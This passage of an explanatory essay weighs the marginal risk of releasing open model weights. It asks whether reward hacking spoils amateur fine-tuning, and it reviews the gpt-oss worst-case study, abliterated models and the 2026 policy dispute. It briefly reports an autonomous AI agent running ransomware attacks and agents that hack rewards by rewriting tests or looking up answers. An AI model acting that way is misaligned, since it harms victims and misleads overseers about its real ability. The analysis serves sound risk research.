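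Ordinary software bugs can have the same effect as JadePuffer's lost key. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) describes ransomware that permanently destroys any file larger than 128 kilobytes instead of locking it, so not even the attackers can restore it. Every publicly available version has this flaw, so new attacks almost always destroy files in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Ransomware accidentally destroys all files larger than 128KB, preventing decryption* reports that researchers suspect AI wrote part of the code, though it may instead come from an older program. Computer Weekly reports that another ransomware tool, Sicarii, also makes recovery impossible because of a flaw in how it handles keys.

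These tools would have hurt the victims even if they had worked, but the malfunction also means that victims without backups lose data they might have bought back. It may also reduce the attackers' income, because victims who know that recovery is impossible have no reason to pay. In principle, this could protect future victims by making broken tools unprofitable.

But an attacker who earns nothing from one attempt may try again. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes a later attack to JadePuffer. That attack used a different ransomware tool and encrypted AI models and their training data. If the attribution is correct, the failure of the first extortion attempt didn't deter the attacker.

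## What does this mean for the risk of releasing model weights?

An attacker whose agent fails can try again with a better model, and companies keep releasing better ones. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider everyone who might download them, for as long as copies exist. If reward hacking spoils most amateur training, a release might be less worrying, depending on how much of the danger comes from that training and how much was already in the released model.

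### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating how much danger a release adds. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. The method borrows from threat modelling in computer security. Reward hacking affects some of its six steps and leaves others unchanged:

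1. Identify the threat, meaning the type of misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. Reward hacking matters only if these people would train a model themselves and lack the skill to do it well.
2. Describe the existing risk, which is what the same people can do without open models. Loopholes in a training environment don't change this.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws. An agent that needs many attempts gives these defences more chances to stop it.
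4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences. Reward hacking lowers the addition if it cancels what training would have contributed.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, perhaps with open models of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Anyone who counts on amateurs to fail is making a large assumption, since nobody appears to have measured how well they do.

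Suppose, for example, that a builder can solve 10 of 100 puzzles with existing tools. A newly released model solves 20, and good training would raise that to 30. The release adds 10 puzzles if the builder uses the model as it is, and 20 if the builder trains it well. Reward hacking can eliminate the gain from training, but not the gain from the model itself. If an equally good model was already free to download, the builder could already solve 20 puzzles, or 30 with good training, so the new release adds nothing, however skilled the builder is.

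Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two real cases. They judged it low for software that finds security weaknesses automatically, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images altered without the subject's consent. Open models can produce such images of specific people, and once somebody publishes a model trained for the purpose, people without the expertise to train it find it much easier to use than image-editing software.

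They also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They caution that the framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks against benefits such as competition and scientific research, and it can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

### Falling back on the original model

In the puzzle example, a builder whose training fails simply goes back to the released model. If the original model's true success rate is u₀ and the trained version's is u₁, a builder who always picks the better one gets:

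success rate = the larger of u₀ and u₁

This can never be lower than u₀, because a loophole in the training environment can reduce only u₁.

But an amateur may choose by the training score, which reward hacking inflates. Wu and Tang's hacked Phi-4-mini would have looked nearly perfect to anyone who scored it with tests it could rewrite, although it solved only 1.2% of the problems when the tests were protected. A builder who trusted that score would keep the worse model and might delete the better one to save disk space.

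A small independent test would usually prevent this mistake. If the original solves 12% of puzzles and the hacked version solves 1.2%, the original will come out ahead about 99% of the time when the builder tries both on 50 new puzzles with a sound checker. Smaller differences are harder to detect. If training had worked and raised the success rate from 12% to 20%, the trained version would come out ahead in the same test only about five times in six. The builder would need a more precise test to choose reliably in that case, but a wrong choice would also matter less.

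The fallback works only if the builder has a sound way to check the agent's outputs, so the argument is strongest for tasks that give quick, reliable results and weakest for tasks that need an expert's judgement. A builder who can't judge the outputs may keep using a damaged agent until a real attempt fails. The builder could lose months or only an afternoon, depending on the task.

Refusals may give a harmful builder another reason not to go back to the released model. When OpenAI researchers gave gpt-oss a set of questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it declined to answer. An amateur who needed training to stop the refusals couldn't use that version instead.

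Other people have often done this work already, though. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that searching the model-sharing site Hugging Face for "abliterated" returns more than 8,000 results. The label describes models that someone has altered to stop refusing requests. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version. His company sells protection against this sort of problem, and many of the 8,000 may be variants of the same few models, but an amateur who wants a model that won't refuse still has plenty to choose from.

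An amateur's training run that fails to teach the intended skill may still make the model more willing to help by accidentally removing its refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. For a realistic estimate of what a builder starts with, u₀ should be the success rate of the released model with its refusals removed.

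### What expert training added to gpt-oss

If the original model sets the least capability an attacker would have, the risk also depends on how much skilled training could add. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* is a rare public attempt to find out. It assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do substantial further training.

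The researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to answer specialist biology questions while browsing the web. It improved substantially on many of their tests. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one internal test and lower on the rest. The two models were about equal on average on a set of outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit.

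The trained model generally scored higher than other open-weight models, but often not by much. It beat DeepSeek R1 by about 3 to 5 points on average in the SecureBio tests, even when R1 could browse the web. On most of the internal biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The researchers gave expert training only to their own model, gpt-oss. They acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get from the other models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

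In cybersecurity, by contrast, training gpt-oss on 264 practice challenges from security competitions raised its score on a separate set of professional challenges so little that chance could explain the difference. The model still scored below o3 on every test. In five simulated computer networks, where an agent has to carry out a sequence of steps, none of the models succeeded without hints.

The researchers give two reasons why training helped more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the biology improvement came from ending the refusals and from web browsing. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused the tests, and browsing helped the trained model make progress only 4% of the time. The trained model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with security.

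This matters for the cap argument because training provided little benefit for reward hacking to cancel. In cybersecurity, even perfectly run training added almost nothing, so an amateur whose training failed could have gone back to the original model and lost almost nothing. In biology, training did help, but an amateur could get part of the same benefit by downloading a version of the model that no longer refuses and connecting it to a search tool.

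The small models had much more room to improve through training than gpt-oss, which OpenAI had trained extensively by reinforcement learning before releasing it. If other developers do the same, downstream builders will gain less from further training, and reward hacking will offer less protection. This is a guess based on one heavily trained model, and a builder with an unusual task might still find a skill that the developer never trained.

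The researchers also estimated how much repeated attempts could make up for a low success rate. They used the formula:

chance of success within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one try, and α is below 1 if the model tends to repeat its failures. From their results, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many tries when searching publicly available code for weaknesses, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

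When it was published in August 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* said that its results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Its abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, concludes more directly that the net new harm from the release is limited. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but it also published the results that count against it, including the biology gains.

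### From expert results to amateurs

Novices should gain less from training a model than OpenAI's researchers did. The researchers say in a footnote that assembling some of their biology data probably takes more expertise than a novice has, so their results help estimate an upper bound on what novices could gain.

The researchers also took precautions against cheating. Solutions to many of the security challenges are available online, and an agent that found them would have earned reward without solving anything. The researchers blocked a list of sites that held solutions, along with any page that contained the answer, and saw no cheating with the browser. They used a separate set of challenges to decide when to stop training. An amateur who skipped this work could easily end up with an agent that had learned to look up answers. That agent would do well in training, but in a real task it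 would have no answers to look up.

Some builders may still exceed an upper estimate for a typical amateur. The researchers say they may have missed some of the model's potential because their training data were limited and their agents used only basic tools. People will keep developing better tools after a release, and amateurs will be able to download those too. If thousands of people try, the most successful may also do much better than the typical one.

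### How far behind are open models?

The gpt-oss study is a poor guide to what open-weight models can do now. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and found the gap had shrunk. In June 2026, Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute said the lag might be only five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Figueiredo also reports that open models could soon have cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber.

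If Strait's figure is right, the open models of June 2026 were roughly as capable as the best closed models of the previous winter. OpenAI had released o3 well before that winter, so open models have probably overtaken o3, whose level an expertly trained gpt-oss mostly failed to reach. Since June, the Chinese company Moonshot has released Kimi K3. CBS News reports Moonshot's claim that K3 still trails the top closed models overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at one kind of task, rebuilding software projects from scratch.

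The lag differs between skills, and a model that matches an older one on tests may do worse in practice, so any single figure is rough. Even a rough figure suggests that an amateur can gain more by waiting than by training. A million-dollar training effort barely improved gpt-oss at cybersecurity because the model lacked general skill at long tasks. An amateur can get more of that skill by downloading a newer model a few months later. Reward hacking can ruin the amateur's own training without slowing down the companies that build these models.

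The short lag also affects the marginal risk of the next release, because when many capable open models already exist, another of similar ability adds little risk, even if all of them are dangerous. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies think nobody can now restrict offensive AI capabilities to people with good intentions. On that view, withholding one model gives little protection against cyberattacks. Withholding a model with a new and dangerous skill in another field could still reduce risk.

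### Small steps and permanent releases

Releases that each add little risk can together add a lot. Suppose harm becomes likely once a freely available model scores 50 on some test, and the best one now scores 30. If each new release scores 3 points higher than the last, every developer can truthfully report a marginal increase of only 3 points, but the seventh release reaches 51. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns of this cumulative effect and recommends that developers consider a model's absolute level of risk as well as what it adds.

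Each developer may reply that a competitor will release something similar anyway. Even if each is right, together they are responsible for the whole rise. Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review whether the accumulated progress has changed what is safe to release. That review needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, because the latest step will always look small against a baseline that moves up with every release.

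A mistaken estimate does more harm because releasing weights is permanent. A company can publish the weights of a closed model later, but it can't withdraw weights that people have copied. A developer that releases a model because amateurs are bad at training is therefore relying on them to stay bad at it. Reward hacking might keep amateurs from getting much out of the model in the year of its release, but the same model becomes more useful to them if someone later finds an easy way to prevent reward hacking or publishes better training environments.

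### One builder can supply many others

The cap argument is about builders who work alone. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups that might misuse an open model: ordinary users who don't modify it, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like the original developer's. They argue that interactions between these groups matter more than any single group, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run.

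Some arithmetic shows how much sharing could change. Suppose 1,000 people each try to train an agent to solve a difficult puzzle game, and each has a 1% chance of success. Without sharing, about ten of them end up with a working agent. If one in twenty successful builders publishes their agent, there is about a 39% chance that everyone gets one:

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)^1000 ≈ 0.39

If half of them publish, the chance is above 99%. When people share, the typical builder's failure rate is a poor predictor of how many people will eventually have a working agent.

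A shared environment can have the same effect. Repairing its loopholes takes skill and time, as the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro found, but an amateur can download the repaired version and train a newer model on the same tasks without repeating that work.

People do share harmful models. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which fits the earlier judgement that open models add considerable risk for altered sexual images. But anyone can tell whether an image generator works by looking at its output. The thousands of models that no longer refuse requests are evidence that people share willing models, but not that they share agents with skills the original model lacked.

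Someone looking for a skilled agent would again face inflated scores. A builder misled by a checker's score may advertise, in good faith, an agent that doesn't work, and others may download it because of that score. This could make a collection of shared agents hard to use for a while. The confusion would protect less than a private failure does, since only one capable user has to test an agent properly and tell the others.

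A model's size also limits who can misuse it. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so for now they expect misuse of frontier open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. An amateur may have to use a smaller model or rent computers from a company that might notice what they are doing.

Because sharing matters so much, the platforms that host models have some influence over the outcome. Kapoor and colleagues thought it feasible to crack down on the distribution of image models made for abuse, though not to stop general image models from spreading. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by distributors and governments, as well as developers, could contribute to a first major attack with AI, and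 makes nine falsifiable predictions.

### The argument over open weights in 2026

Kimi K3 turned a long-running disagreement over open-weight models into a public dispute. On July 24, 2026, a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging American policymakers not to restrict these models prematurely. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the campaign to shock that a Chinese open model had approached the performance of the best American ones. The letter had 25 signatories when it appeared (Lichtenberg, 2026, in Fortune) and 235 by August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI signed later, and Prime Intellect, which runs the Environments Hub, also signed.

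The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control released weights and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that closed models can also fail or leak, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, in the same month, supports the point about defence. CBS News reports that safeguards on leading closed models blocked some of the company's work as a suspected attack, so it used open-weight models instead.

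Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign. He replied that the company had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might act quickly while a defence takes years to organise. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

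Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the signatories build on open models or sell the chips and computing services that run them, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones, and critics accused it of trying to protect that business. Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply discusses how well amateurs can train a model. The signatories could have used the cap argument, but it would have fit poorly with their claim that open weights let every organisation adapt AI to its own needs, because loopholes that ruin the work of careless criminals would also ruin that of careless hospitals and start-ups.

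The signatories also ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The evidence so far seems to support them. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence and security institute, says that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. But some of the difference may come from reporting, because companies that run closed models can watch for abuse and report it, while nobody sees how open models are used on private computers. RUSI wants the British government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before criminal use of those models becomes routine.

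Commentators also disagree about how much caution is reasonable. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of a "digital feudalism" in which concern about speculative risks keeps the best models behind paywalls. It notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because the model was weaker than the best closed models. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that companies should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights, and that government reviews should include open models. It concedes that some of the most disturbing incidents have involved closed models.

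In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected the US government to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist and reported that China was considering limits on AI exports, including open-weight models. If the US barred American businesses from using Chinese models, an amateur with harmful goals could still download one. Amodei points out that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

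### Which builder should a developer test for?

Before release, a developer can test a model as it is, after amateurs have trained it, or after experts have. Testing it as it is underestimates the risk if the model refuses, as the zero for gpt-oss shows. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference between a model with safeguards and one without grows with model size. The most basic test should therefore use a version that no longer refuses.

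Expert training gives the highest estimate. Together, the two results show whether a test with amateurs would tell the developer anything useful:

| Original model with refusals removed | After expert training | What amateur failure would change |
|---|---|---|
| Below the danger level | Below the danger level | Little, because amateurs should do no better than experts |
| Above the danger level | Above the danger level | Little, because builders can use the model without training it |
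| Below the danger level | Above the danger level | Possibly a lot, unless a skilled builder shares a working agent |

Reward hacking matters to the decision only in the last row. The gpt-oss results belong in the first row by OpenAI's own standards, because the trained model generally scored no higher than o3, which was below the High level. A newer, stronger model could go straight to the second row if its developer has already taught it most of what an expert could add.

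For the case in the last row, a developer might test the model with amateurs and release it if they fail. The test could use harmless tasks of similar difficulty, give volunteers ordinary tools and ready-made environments, and measure true success with a checker they never see. This would be valuable research because it would replace guesses about amateurs with evidence. To use it as a basis for release, the developer would have to report the best result as well as the average, and even the best of a few dozen volunteers could fall well short of the best of many thousands of downloaders. Until someone shows that working agents don't spread, it is also safer to assume that an amateur can eventually get whatever a skilled builder is willing to publish.

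That assumption needn't apply equally to every model. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below them. They also describe options between full release and none. Z.AI, the Chinese company that helped write their framework, first gave selected security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened it more widely through an online service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release lets a developer learn how people use a model while it can still be withdrawn, but not what they will do once they can train it.

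Developers can also deliberately try to make harmful training fail, which would be more dependable than hoping that builders make mistakes. Removing dangerous knowledge after training hasn't worked well so far. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo the removal. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data more promising, because a builder can't simply reactivate something the model never learned. The gpt-oss researchers saw little effect when they roughly halved some of the biology-related data, but halving is a much weaker measure than thorough filtering. Filtering also doesn't stop a builder from giving the model dangerous information later.

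Reward hacking can affect the test, whichever builder the developer has in mind. If the experts' training environment has a loophole, their model may learn to cheat instead of learning the dangerous skill. It would then do badly on a sound test, and the developer could mistake a failed training run for the limit of what the model can do. A score below the original model's would be an obvious warning, but an unchanged score could mean either that training failed or that the model had nothing left to learn. To tell which had happened, evaluators would have to review what the agent did during training as well as check its final score.
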